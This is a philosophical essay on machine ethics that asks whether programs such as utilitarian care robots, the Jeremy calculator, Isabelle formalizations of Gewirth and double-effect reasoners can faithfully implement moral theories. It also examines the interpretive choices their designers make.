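# Can a program faithfully carry out a moral theory?

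## What it means to put a moral theory into a program

In machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, researchers try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. One way is to write a moral theory, a general account of what makes acts right or wrong, as a program. Suppose a firm that sells care robots for the home tells its engineers to make a robot utilitarian. On the simplest version of utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if it produces at least as much total well-being as any alternative open to the agent. It is not obvious whether the engineers can program the theory itself or only their own reading of it, even though the theory seems well suited to software because it deals in amounts and totals.

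Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three built-in laws in 1942, and Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987. *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991) describes what a robot would need in order to follow each of the main families of ethical theory. Gips had heard of one actual computer system of this kind. Peter Danielson's virtuous robots for virtual games followed in 1992. The field took shape in 2005, at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) highlights contributions including a program that learned to apply duties about informed consent, a mechanized logic of obligation, and a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) identifies 48 machines that researchers had built or described in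 enough detail for someone else to build.

### From the theory to a verdict

The AAAI (2005) symposium papers include a design for almost exactly the robot the firm requested. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) sketched, but did not build, a utilitarian home robot that would mop the floor, make tea, wipe the kitchen counter and call an ambulance if its user had a stroke. Cloos wrote down most of the design choices, so the design is a good example for studying how a program gets from a theory to a verdict.

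The theory as written comes from philosophers and leaves a good deal open. Gips gave consequentialist theories (those that judge acts by their results) the general form of a sum, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the amount of good that comes to person i and wᵢ is the weight on that person. A classical utilitarian makes all the weights equal. An egoist sets his own weight to 1 and everybody else's to 0, and someone concerned with justice might give extra weight to the badly off. Classical utilitarianism therefore settles the weights, but not what p measures or who counts as a person. Gips asks about people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots.

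Somebody therefore has to choose an interpretation. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) lists candidates for p that include pleasure minus pain, a ranking of higher and lower pleasures, the reduction of suffering and the satisfaction of preferences. Somebody must also decide how far into the future outcomes matter, and whether intended or actual outcomes count. Cloos chose health, partly for the philosophical reason that well-being is a matter of functioning properly, and partly because a robot needs something it can measure. Cloos also chose to count only the user. A second version of the robot would measure pleasure and pain, and a third would aim at something like happiness and count a second person as well.

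Cloos presents these versions as successive improvements, so they do not by themselves show that utilitarianism permits all three. But they would sometimes give different verdicts, for instance on a painful treatment that improves the user's health, so an engineer who stops at the first version has chosen between those verdicts. A theory underdetermines the program when its text is compatible with several programs that give different verdicts.

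The next step is a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, which someone can use to check it. Cloos's robot should choose the action with the greatest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The probabilities come from medical statistics, experts and a questionnaire that the user fills in. The designer sets the utilities, giving death −1000 and optimal vital signs +1000. A body temperature of 108°F or more is fatal and so gets −1000, while a fever of 104°F might get −800.

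Cloos argues that this scale avoids arbitrariness because the best and worst values of a vital sign are facts about the human species. That is a fair defence of the end points, but not of the −800 assigned to a fever of 104°F. If we take the numbers at face value and treat each outcome as final, a gamble with probability p of death, and perfect vital signs otherwise, has an expected utility of −1000p + 1000(1 − p), or 1000 − 2000p. This is higher than the fever's −800 whenever p is below 0.9, so a robot with these utilities would expose its user to an 85% risk of death to avoid a fever that was sure to happen otherwise. Cloos offered the figure only as an illustration, and any designer who noticed the problem would change it. But the designer would have to choose the new figure too, since neither utilitarianism nor physiology determines how bad a fever is compared with a chance of dying.

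Programmers then turn the specification into code. Cloos proposes tracking the state of the user and the home with Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables with probabilities attached to the links, and using a planning method that looks for the best sequence of actions. This stage also involves substantive choices. When speed conflicts with safety, the robot resolves the conflict using reward values that somebody set during design. Stenseke argues that leeway at this stage matters as much as leeway earlier on. Even if a community and its developers agreed completely on the theory and its role in decisions, the developers could still build a robot that fails to reflect the morality the community had in mind. The ethicist who can help with the interpretation also often cannot judge the algorithm, and the engineer has the opposite problem.

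Last, the robot needs a description of its situation. A wearable monitor sends it the user's heart trace and blood pressure, and databases list which household products are poisonous. Engineers also have to supply non-moral background facts, such as that people slip on wet floors, before the system can derive anything. If these facts are wrong, even a flawless program will give bad verdicts. The machine computes a verdict, for example that it should call an ambulance now, only after all these steps, and this computation is the only step that involves no human decision.

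### Whether a utilitarian robot should calculate

Many utilitarians would question the assumption the engineers have made so far, that a utilitarian robot is one that calculates utilities. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whereas a decision procedure is a method for choosing acts. A theory can supply a criterion without recommending that anyone use it as a decision procedure. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who rejected the theory because people could not apply it in practice had confused its criterion of rightness with a decision procedure, and that their arguments therefore fail.

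Cloos uses the same distinction to answer two objections to utilitarian machines. One is that the theory requires omniscience, since the right act is the one that actually turns out best. The other is that no computer could calculate every action's consequences for everyone. Cloos replies that both objections rest on mistaking a criterion for a procedure, and that a robot can use expected utility as its procedure while actual utility remains the criterion.

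A utilitarian can take the distinction between criterion and decision procedure much further. *Types of Utilitarianism* explains that act utilitarians treat rules like "don't lie" as guides to follow almost always, because people who do so bring about better outcomes. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, uses the term "indirect utilitarianism" for views like R. M. Hare's and Peter Railton's, which separate the criterion from the procedure.

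The case for rules may be stronger for a robot than for a person. Stenseke tells a story about a machine called Benthamizer, which computes every possible outcome before it acts. It does well at a town meeting on the budget, but when a fire breaks out in the square, it is still computing after another robot, which follows simple rules, has begun the evacuation. Faster hardware may not solve this problem. Stenseke argues that nearly all the decision problems that arise in moral theories are intractable, in the technical sense that the time needed to solve them grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. In the story, the townspeople also come to distrust Benthamizer because they cannot follow its calculations. An upgrade that lets it follow rules makes it faster and easier to understand, though the full calculation would sometimes have done better.

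The firm's request is therefore ambiguous. The firm could be asking for a robot that calculates utilities, or for one whose behaviour produces as much well-being as possible. Which design would do the latter is an empirical question outside the theory. An engineer might reasonably conclude that the best utilitarian robot follows a short list of fixed rules and calculates no utilities. Its designers would then have to do the calculation themselves, to work out which rules produce the most well-being.

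### Three things "faithful" can mean

A program might be faithful to a moral theory by giving the same verdicts. It might also reach them for the same reasons, at least in the modest sense that it uses the considerations that are relevant under the theory. Engineers often mean instead that the code meets its specification. A small invented example shows how easily a program can be faithful in one of these senses but not another.

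Ada lives with her husband Ben. At three in the morning, the care robot can wake Ada to take a tablet or let her sleep until seven. Waking her would raise her well-being by 2 units and lower Ben's by 3, because he sleeps lightly and has work in the morning. Letting her sleep would change neither. The total for waking Ada is −1, so on the utilitarian criterion the robot should let her sleep.

Suppose the robot has only a quiet-hours rule, which forbids waking anyone between eleven and seven unless someone's vital signs show an emergency. The robot correctly lets Ada sleep, but the rule doesn't take anyone's well-being into account. On a night when the tablet mattered more than her sleep, the same rule would give the wrong answer.

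Suppose instead that the specification requires the robot to maximize its registered user's well-being, as in Cloos's first version, and that the code does this without error. The program compares 2 with 0 and wakes Ada. It meets its specification but doesn't choose the action that utilitarianism requires.

Finally, suppose the specification stays the same, but the programmer makes a mistake and the code adds up the well-being of everyone in the house. The program calculates −1 and lets Ada sleep. Because of this bug, it now gives the theory's verdict for the theory's reasons.

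A fully faithful implementation gives the same verdicts as the theory, for the same reasons. Program verification can prove that code matches its specification, which is useful but falls short of full faithfulness. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a robot that predicted the results of its own plans and assigned negative utilities to breaches of Asimov's laws. Nallur points out that a single typo in the code could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

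Checking the verdicts is harder, because someone has to know independently what the theory implies. Nallur found no settled way to do it. Many implementers run their program on a well-known dilemma and count it a success if the program resolves the dilemma in a particular way, but that result is weak evidence about how the program handles any other case.

Indirect utilitarians face a separate difficulty about reasons. The designers may have chosen the quiet-hours rule because, over thousands of nights, it produces more well-being than any alternative they could think of. In that case there is a utilitarian reason for letting Ada sleep, but it is the designers' reason and appears nowhere in the program. Whether the robot is faithful to utilitarianism depends on whether the program itself must contain the theory or whether it is enough that the designers used the theory to choose the rule.

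### Where the ethics sits in the machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four types of ethical agent. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have moral consequences of any sort, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, as when a cash machine checks the account and pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethically relevant information, then work out what to do by fitting general principles to the situation. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the standard example.

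The quiet-hours robot is an implicit ethical agent, and Cloos's robot is meant to be an explicit one. Moor thinks of explicit agents as acting *from* ethics, while lesser machines only act according to it, and he considers a robot that is only implicitly ethical too modest a goal. An indirect utilitarian can disagree, because on that view we should build the implicit agent if it does more good.

Engineers can also put ethics into a program in different ways. The top-down approach encodes a particular theory, usually as a formal rule-following system, which reaches verdicts by applying explicitly stated rules to symbols or numbers. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns its standards from examples or feedback. Learning is attractive partly because, as Allen and colleagues observe, engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but nobody has a clear specification of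 moral behaviour.

A medical program by Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson has elements of both. It deals with cases where a patient refuses treatment and a doctor must either accept this or try to change the patient's mind. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons score each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. If a patient refuses an antibiotic because of a long-standing religious belief, and the likely complications are mild, accepting scores +2, −1, −1 and trying again scores −1, +1, +1. The scheme allows 18 such sets of scores. The Andersons gave the program the right answer for 4 of them, and it learned a principle that gave the right answer for the other 14. Under this principle, the doctor should challenge the decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to avoid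 harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

The result is impressive within its small domain, and anyone can read and criticize the learned principle. But the standard of success has changed, because the "right answers" came from a published discussion that the Andersons took to represent a consensus among bioethicists. If the program is faithful to anything, it is faithful to those experts' judgments. People also chose the duties and the scale. Because the program learned the principle, the Andersons did not have to write it themselves, but they still had to make most of the other decisions.

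Researchers disagree about whether a program, and a formal rule-following system in particular, can faithfully implement a moral theory. Some hold that it can if someone first states the theory precisely enough. Critics reply that the theory always leaves gaps, so the program carries out the ethics of the designers who fill them. Others hold that moral judgment does not consist in applying rules, so no set of rules could reproduce it. A fourth view would use decided cases instead of principles, as in casuistry, which settles a new case by comparing it with old ones.

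## The case that a program can follow a moral theory faithfully

Most of the people who think a program can faithfully implement a moral theory are logicians and computer scientists, called "formalists" here. They argue roughly as follows. A moral theory makes claims, such as that every agent has a right to freedom. Any claim that can be stated precisely can also be written in a logic. A theorem prover, software that finds or checks proofs in a stated logic, can then show what follows from the claims. Turning a theory into formulas takes many choices, but each ends up as a line in a file, where other people can read it, object to it and correct it.

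The last step matters most because it lets formalists admit that theories leave gaps somebody has to fill. They can add that a formal version at least shows how the gaps were filled.

Writing moral claims in a logic is harder than it sounds. The natural choice is a deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. But standard deontic logic runs into contradictions with obligations that take effect only after a violation. For example, a robot ought not to break a vase, but if it does, it ought to tell the owner. Newer logics avoid the contradictions with a conditional operator, O(tell | broken), which means that the robot ought to tell the owner given that the vase is broken. There are many such logics, and someone has to choose which one to use.

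*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that lets researchers experiment with this choice. It has three layers: a logic at the bottom, a moral or legal theory written in that logic, and examples and applications at the top. If an example comes out wrong, the researcher can revise the theory or change the logic.

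This is practical because all three layers sit inside higher-order logic, which is expressive enough to define the operators of other logics. For example, "possibly φ" is true at a world w if φ is true at some world v that is accessible from w, so a researcher can define ◇φ as λw.∃v(Rwv ∧ φv), where R is the accessibility relation. With a definition like this for each operator, an existing prover such as Isabelle can reason in the new logic, and nobody has to write a new prover. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no procedure can settle every question in it, but Benzmüller and colleagues found in their case studies that this often was not a problem. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) argues for the same pluralism about logics.

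Anderson and Anderson, whose medical program learned a principle from four cases, make the bolder claim that programming a theory can improve ethics itself, because it forces people to examine details that they could leave vague in prose. Their evidence is the learned principle, which they believe was implicit in the ethicists' judgments although nobody had stated it. They also describe a way to find gaps in the scheme. If two dilemmas get the same scores on every duty but ethicists answer them differently, the scheme must be missing a morally relevant feature or its scale must be too coarse.

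This test is useful and would be hard to run on a theory written in prose, where two cases rarely have exactly the same description. However, it only shows that something is missing, and the ethicists still have to work out what it is.

### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that anyone who acts must either accept a moral principle, his Principle of Generic Consistency, or contradict themselves. The principle implies that every agent who acts for purposes has a claim right to freedom and well-being, so others ought not to interfere with either.

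Gewirth argues in the first person. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods. I therefore have a claim right to them. This reasoning relies only on the fact that I act for purposes, so every other agent has the same right.

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) describe the version of this argument that they wrote for Isabelle in 2018. They combined a logic of conditional obligation with David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "now". In Kaplan's sense, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anybody utters it, as "I am here now" seems to be. This let Fuenmayor and Benzmüller express what every agent must accept from his or her own point of view.

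They found that the argument needed some premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If an agent must regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to come about.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not possible.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. This strengthens Kant's "ought implies can" to "ought implies *ought to* can", which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think is closer to what Gewirth wrote.

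With these additions, the proof works. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so I ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them, so nobody ought to interfere with them, which is what having a claim right means in this system. Isabelle can check the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. A companion program also found a tiny model, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all the axioms are true. This shows that the axioms don't contradict each other, which matters because anything can be proved from contradictory axioms.

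Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they fixed as minor, but the argument depends heavily on the new premises. A sceptic about Gewirth will ask why my need for freedom should oblige anyone else to leave me alone. In the formal version, the premise about goodness yields an obligation that I be free, and the notation does not record whose obligation this is, or whether it is prudential or moral. A few lines later, the same obligation becomes a demand on other people.

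The premise about interference is also odd if read literally. It implies that when a flood makes someone's well-being impossible, some individual has interfered with it, and that a person who makes someone's life much worse but leaves well-being barely possible has not interfered at all.

A formalist could welcome both criticisms, because anyone can make them after reading a few lines of the file, whereas people have argued for decades about whether and where the prose version goes wrong. But the theorem is about Gewirth's argument as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller repaired it. It is part of Gewirth's theory only if every agent must accept the added premises, and Isabelle cannot help answer that question. Singh and Olson have each formalized part of Kant's ethics, and the same question arises there.

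### The doctrine of double effect

A theorem about rights is still a long way from a verdict on a particular act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, got as far as verdicts by formalizing something smaller. The doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, concerns acts that have both good and bad effects. In their version, such an act is permissible if it meets five conditions:

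1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some positive threshold.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in the situation at all.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider the fifth condition an important part of the doctrine, but they left it out of the formal version because it requires a kind of counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute.

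They then tried the program on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop it only by pushing a third person in front of it. The program permits the switch and forbids the push, and the two cases differ only on the fourth condition. The doctrine's defenders want these verdicts, which also fit the choices people made in an earlier experiment by Hauser and colleagues.

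The programmers supplied several things that the doctrine does not. They gave each death a utility of −1 and everything else 0, and set the threshold at 0.5. Counted at a single moment, one death instead of two is a gain of 1, which passes this threshold but would fail one of 1.5. The doctrine requires the good to outweigh the bad by a significant amount but does not define that amount. The programmers also gave the program the agent's obligation to save the two people, from which it inferred the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say they would have liked the agent to derive the obligation from more basic premises.

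The hardest part was defining a means. On their definition, a bad effect is a means to a good one if the good effect no longer follows once we delete every formula that mentions the things involved in the bad effect. In the pushing case, if we delete the formulas about the third person, nothing stops the trolley, so that person's death counts as a means. In the switching case, the other two still survive after the same deletion, so the death does not count as a means.

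Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is far from perfect. If someone hits a window with a bat, for instance, the test removes the window as well as the bat, so no window breaks. The pushing verdict has a similar weakness. The person's body stops the trolley, not the death, but the definition gives the expected answer because it removes the whole person rather than just the death.

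The project makes good sense of the idea that a faithful program must follow the theory's reasons as well as reach its verdicts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a human. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. The outcome is the same, but only the other car complies with the doctrine. Checking compliance therefore requires access to a car's intentions as well as its behaviour and utilities, and a black-box system does not provide access to intentions.

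### Proving that an agent picks the most ethical plan

Other formalists take an ethical policy as given and prove that a program follows it. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent of this kind and proved that it always chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, explains how this works for an unmanned aircraft.

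The aircraft normally follows stored plans that obey the rules of the air. If none of these works, a planner generates new ones and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. The policy ranks these concerns by how bad violating them would be. The agent compares plans by their worst violation first, then by how many violations they involve at each rank.

Suppose the aircraft is low on fuel and has three options. Landing in a field with people violates a concern of rank 5. Landing in a field with power lines or on an empty public road violates a concern of rank 4, but landing in the field with power lines also violates one of rank 3. So the agent lands on the road.

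For the proof, they used model checking, in which software explores every state that a modelled program can reach. In their scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any point. They proved that whenever the agent's plan violated some concern, every plan it had not yet tried violated a concern at least as serious. The software explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property.

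This result is solid but narrow. The policy was a short ranked list, not a moral theory, so most of the interpretive work was finished before the proof began. The ranking also ignores how badly a plan violates a concern, so it would treat a field with one person in it the same as a field with fifty. Everything depends on the planner's labels, which were written by hand for each scenario.

A discrepancy in the 2013 paper also illustrates what such a proof cannot detect. In one scenario, the brakes fail before take-off, and the unmanned aircraft must turn left into some runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. In the text, hitting the manned aircraft has rank 4, the worst, and damaging the unmanned aircraft has rank 1, but the printed code reverses the ranks. This is probably a misprint, because the agent turned left as it should.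 But an agent that used the printed ranks would carry straight on, and a proof that it always followed its policy would still succeed.

More recent work mostly extends this approach. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) uses model checking on an abstract model of an autonomous system, with actions sorted into obligatory, permissible and forbidden. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a logic by Priya and Rao that combines obligation with time. Priya and Rao tried it on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend.

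Drechsler and Plump want formal checks used throughout an AI system's training. Their demonstration is a short program that compares actions using a table of prioritized properties. If an attacker asks where somebody is, the program ranks lying above telling the truth because protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness only 50, so nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives. When two actions violate exactly the same properties, the program reports that the ethical model does not settle the matter. Drechsler and Plump caution that a proof holds only relative to the chosen specification and model of the world, and that verifying the internals of arbitrary large language models is unrealistic with current techniques.

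In Drechsler and Plump's table, non-discrimination is a strict rule, which no priority can override, but protection of life is not. So if one action discriminates and the only alternative endangers someone's life, the program will choose to endanger the life. Drechsler and Plump offer the table only as an illustration, and anyone who dislikes this result can change it by editing one word. Formalists say this is what is good about the method. But a proof that the program applies the table correctly would not show that the table needed editing.

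### What a proof leaves open

In October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) uses this example to argue that proving a program correct does not guarantee that it will do what people want. Designers build a program around a model of the world, which leaves most things out. A proof can relate the program to the model, but we have no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. If the designers forgot to include the moon in their model, a proof would not have revealed the omission.

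A moral program depends on a model of the world too, but its specification also has to capture the moral theory. Smith's argument also applies here, because a proof about the code cannot show that the specification matches what Gewirth or the Catholic theologians meant.

A better-known attack on verification has less bearing on moral theories. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program is a causal model of that structure, and no proof can guarantee how it will perform. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, a furious letter signed by ten researchers, replied that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Whoever was right, the problem is the same for a payroll program as for a utilitarian one. One of the ten, Nancy Leveson, later wrote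 in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Her point is close to Smith's and does bear on moral theories.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) give an example from their own work, in which they used the doctrine of double effect to control a smart home. When there was a fire at night, the house was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but it did not. The designers had given "the lights are on" a utility of −1, because lights use electricity, and people's safety a utility of +10. Turning on the lights would have let people see, leave and reach safety, so a bad effect would have been a means to a good one, which the doctrine forbids. It would also have broken the rule against intending a bad effect, since the model lists the lights being on as an intended effect.

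The program applied its rules correctly. Dennis and Fisher say that the team had not fully grasped what the rules implied, and they doubt that stakeholders asked to approve the system would have noticed either. The team could not agree on a solution at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then be harmless, and the evacuation could go ahead.

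The smart home's definition of a means also differs from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's. It counts a bad effect as a means if the good effect would not have happened without it, with everything else in the causal model left alone. If the model of the trolley case treats the pushed person's body as what stops the trolley and the death as a separate result, then the two people would have survived even if the third had not died, so the death is not a means. With +1 for each life saved and −1 for the death, the smart home's rules would permit the push that the other program forbids, unless someone also gave a negative value to being thrown onto the track. Both definitions are reasonable ways to make the doctrine precise, so the doctrine alone does not determine which one a program should use.

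Formalists have two replies, the more modest being that people can test a specification even though they cannot prove it right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller suggest judging a set of axioms by whether it proves what it should and nothing it shouldn't. Dennis and Fisher similarly distinguish checking that the code follows the ethical rules from checking that the rules are right. To check the rules, they use scenarios where they already know the right answer. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it always evacuates when there is a fire, by day or by night. Such tests are valuable, but the right answers have to come from somewhere other than the formal rules.

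The more ambitious reply is that human readers also have to fill the gaps in a theory. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller point out that someone who hears Gewirth's principle for the first time will not know what a "generic right" is, or that one person's right puts others under an obligation. They must learn the theory around the principle to understand it, and a machine has to get the same understanding from axioms and definitions. Two human followers of Gewirth may well fill the gaps differently, and neither has to write down how, as a programmer does. If gaps in the theory make every program unfaithful, it is hard to see how any human Kantian or utilitarian could be faithful either.

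This is a good answer to the objection that a program is unfaithful simply because somebody had to interpret the theory first. It is less convincing in cases where the interpretation is wrong. A person who applied the doctrine of double effect to a burning house and concluded that the lights had to stay off would assume she had misunderstood the doctrine. The smart home's designers were able to recognize that mistake because they already knew that people should get out of a burning house, but the smart home itself had no way to do so.

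## The case that coded ethics expresses its designers' judgments

The smart home kept its lights off because its designers had given "the lights are on" a utility of −1, and nobody could have found that number in the doctrine of double effect. Some critics of machine ethics think every moral program depends on choices like this one, so its ethics belongs partly to the people who made them. Their argument goes like this:

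1. A moral theory leaves some questions open, and the answers affect which acts are right.
2. A program cannot give verdicts until its code answers those questions.
3. Programmers answer them by using their own moral judgment.
4. So the program's verdicts depend partly on the programmers' moral judgment, and not just on the theory.

Utilitarianism supports the first premise well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* points out that even its single principle leaves open what is good and whose good counts. The second premise is hard to deny, because a running program, unlike a philosopher, can't leave a question open. Even printing "no answer" is a way of handling the case. The third premise is much more doubtful.

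Wendell Wallach writes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that the values in a robot are largely those of its engineers and designers, or of the companies they work for. In *Ethics for Machines*, J. Storrs Hall argues that when a person plays chess, the intelligent part was learning to play, and that in a chess program the programmers did that part. Hall concludes that the moral agent behind the programs of the time was the programmer, who should also take the blame if they did something bad. In AI4Europe's *Ethics for Machines?* (2021), Vincent Müller also holds the makers responsible. He writes a car's braking rule as "if H = 1 and M = 0, set B = 1" and points out that a toaster runs the same rule. He argues that neither machine has any obligations, so machine ethics concerns only the obligations of the people who make machines.

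Hall and Müller may well be right about blame, but that does not settle whether a program can be faithful to a theory. A spreadsheet can apply the tax rules correctly even though it owes no tax and nobody would blame it for a mistake. The argument about designers' judgments succeeds only if something other than the theory determines the verdicts.

### What Jeremy's programmers had to settle

The program Jeremy is a good test of the argument because it does little except apply a theory. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, present it as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism with simplified inputs. As they state the theory, the right act is the one likely to result in the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. They started with this theory because it is clearly an attempt to make ethics computable. Jeremy Bentham, one of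 its creators, called the method "moral arithmetic".

The user types in a possible action and the name of a person it affects. The user then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three levels of likelihood, and does the same for every other person and action. Jeremy turns the levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the levels of likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It then calculates

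net pleasure = Σ pᵢlᵢ

where pᵢ is the pleasure score for person i and lᵢ is the likelihood score. If a concert is somewhat likely to be very pleasurable for Ada and very likely to be somewhat displeasurable for Ben, it scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. Jeremy shows the user the action with the highest total, or all of them if there is a tie.

This is about as simple as a moral program can be, but its programmers still had to make many choices, including the likelihood scores. A somewhat likely strong pleasure scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and a very likely mild one scores 0.8, so Jeremy recommends the strong pleasure. If the programmers had set the likelihood scores at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which fit the same words about as well, the strong pleasure would score 0.8 and the mild one 0.9, and Jeremy would recommend the mild one.

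The pleasure scale also has a floor of −2, so agony scores the same as a very unpleasant afternoon. If an act is very likely to put one person in agony and very likely to give three others a mild pleasure, it scores −1.6 + 2.4 = 0.8, which is better than doing nothing. Utilitarians accept that one person's suffering can be outweighed, but many would say agony is far more than twice as bad as a mild pleasure is good.

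Jeremy has no input for how long a pleasure lasts, although Bentham thought duration mattered and Anderson and colleagues kept it as a factor in their later approach. One user might enter a mild pleasure that lasts all week as "very pleasurable", while another enters it as "somewhat pleasurable". Jeremy also prompts for the name of a *person*, although Bentham thought that animals' suffering counts. The arithmetic would work equally well if the user entered a dog's name, but nothing on the form suggests doing so.

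The phrase "likely to result in the greatest net pleasure" has more than one meaning. Suppose one act is certain to produce 1 unit of pleasure, and another has a 40% chance of producing 4 units and a 60% chance of producing none. The second has the higher expected value, 1.6 against 1, but the first will probably turn out better. Jeremy's formula uses expected value. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, defines the right act by the pleasure and pain it produces, without mentioning likelihood. On that definition, Jeremy's formula can only be a decision procedure.

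Anderson and colleagues conclude that machines can follow Bentham's theory at least as well as people, given the same data. They add that an ideal version of such a program might do better, since it could do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. The comparison is plausible, because a person applying the theory would face the same open questions. But Jeremy's user only supplies words such as "somewhat likely", and the programmers chose the numbers assigned to them.

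### The same inputs with different code

People can also feed a program false or slanted descriptions, which is a separate problem. To see what the code contributes, we can keep the inputs fixed and change the code.

Suppose a robot in a care home can arrange one event this afternoon. Act A is an hour in the garden, which would give three residents and two dogs 2 units of pleasure each. Act B is a concert, which would give two other residents 4 units each. All of these outcomes are certain, and nobody else is affected. Here are four ways to write the code:

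| What the code does | Act A | Act B | Recommended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up everyone's pleasure | 10 | 8 | A |
| Averages over those affected | 2 | 4 | B |
| Averages over a fixed population of ten | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Adds up the humans' pleasure only | 6 | 8 | B |

A critic might take this table as proof that utilitarianism permits either verdict, but the rows differ from each other in different ways.

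The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines classic utilitarianism in terms of the total amount of good, so a programmer who averages has departed from the theory rather than filled a gap in it. Averaging over a fixed population does not change the verdict here, because dividing both totals by ten cannot change which is larger. Averaging over only those affected does change the verdict, and it is hard to defend as a moral view of any kind. If a third resident wandered into the concert and got 1 unit of pleasure, the concert's score would drop from 4 to 3, although nobody was worse off.

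Choosing between moral theories is a moral judgment. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes a hospital example in which researchers wrote several rival ethical codes in the same logic. The "harsh utilitarian" code ends one patient's life support to provide organs for five people and delays another patient's expensive pain medication, while the most benevolent code does neither. The logic can express both, so people must decide which one the machines will follow. But a program can still carry out the chosen theory faithfully, even if its designers were wrong to choose that theory.

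The dogs are a harder case. If the firm asked only for a "utilitarian" robot, it left open whose good counts, and a programmer who leaves out the dogs has filled a gap. If the firm asked for Bentham's theory, the same programmer has made a mistake. The number of gaps in a theory therefore depends on how precisely we specify it. Critics tend to see many gaps because they discuss utilitarianism in general, while formalists tend to discuss one exact version, which looks complete. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the exact version exists only because someone has already answered the open questions.

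Even Bentham's theory doesn't settle how many units of pleasure a dog gets from an hour in the garden. At 2 units per dog, the garden wins 10 to 8. At 1 unit each there is a tie, and at half a unit the concert wins 8 to 7. A hedonist can say that the dogs feel a definite amount of pleasure and the programmer doesn't know what it is. If there is no definite amount, the programmer is filling a gap in the theory by choosing a number, and the verdict depends on that choice.

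Other choices should make no moral difference, such as the programming language, the order in which the program adds people up, or whether it multiplies every score by ten. But adding the same constant to every score can change the verdict when two acts affect different numbers of individuals. If the programmer subtracts 1 from each affected individual's score, the garden gets 5 × 1 = 5 and the concert gets 2 × 3 = 6, which reverses the verdict.

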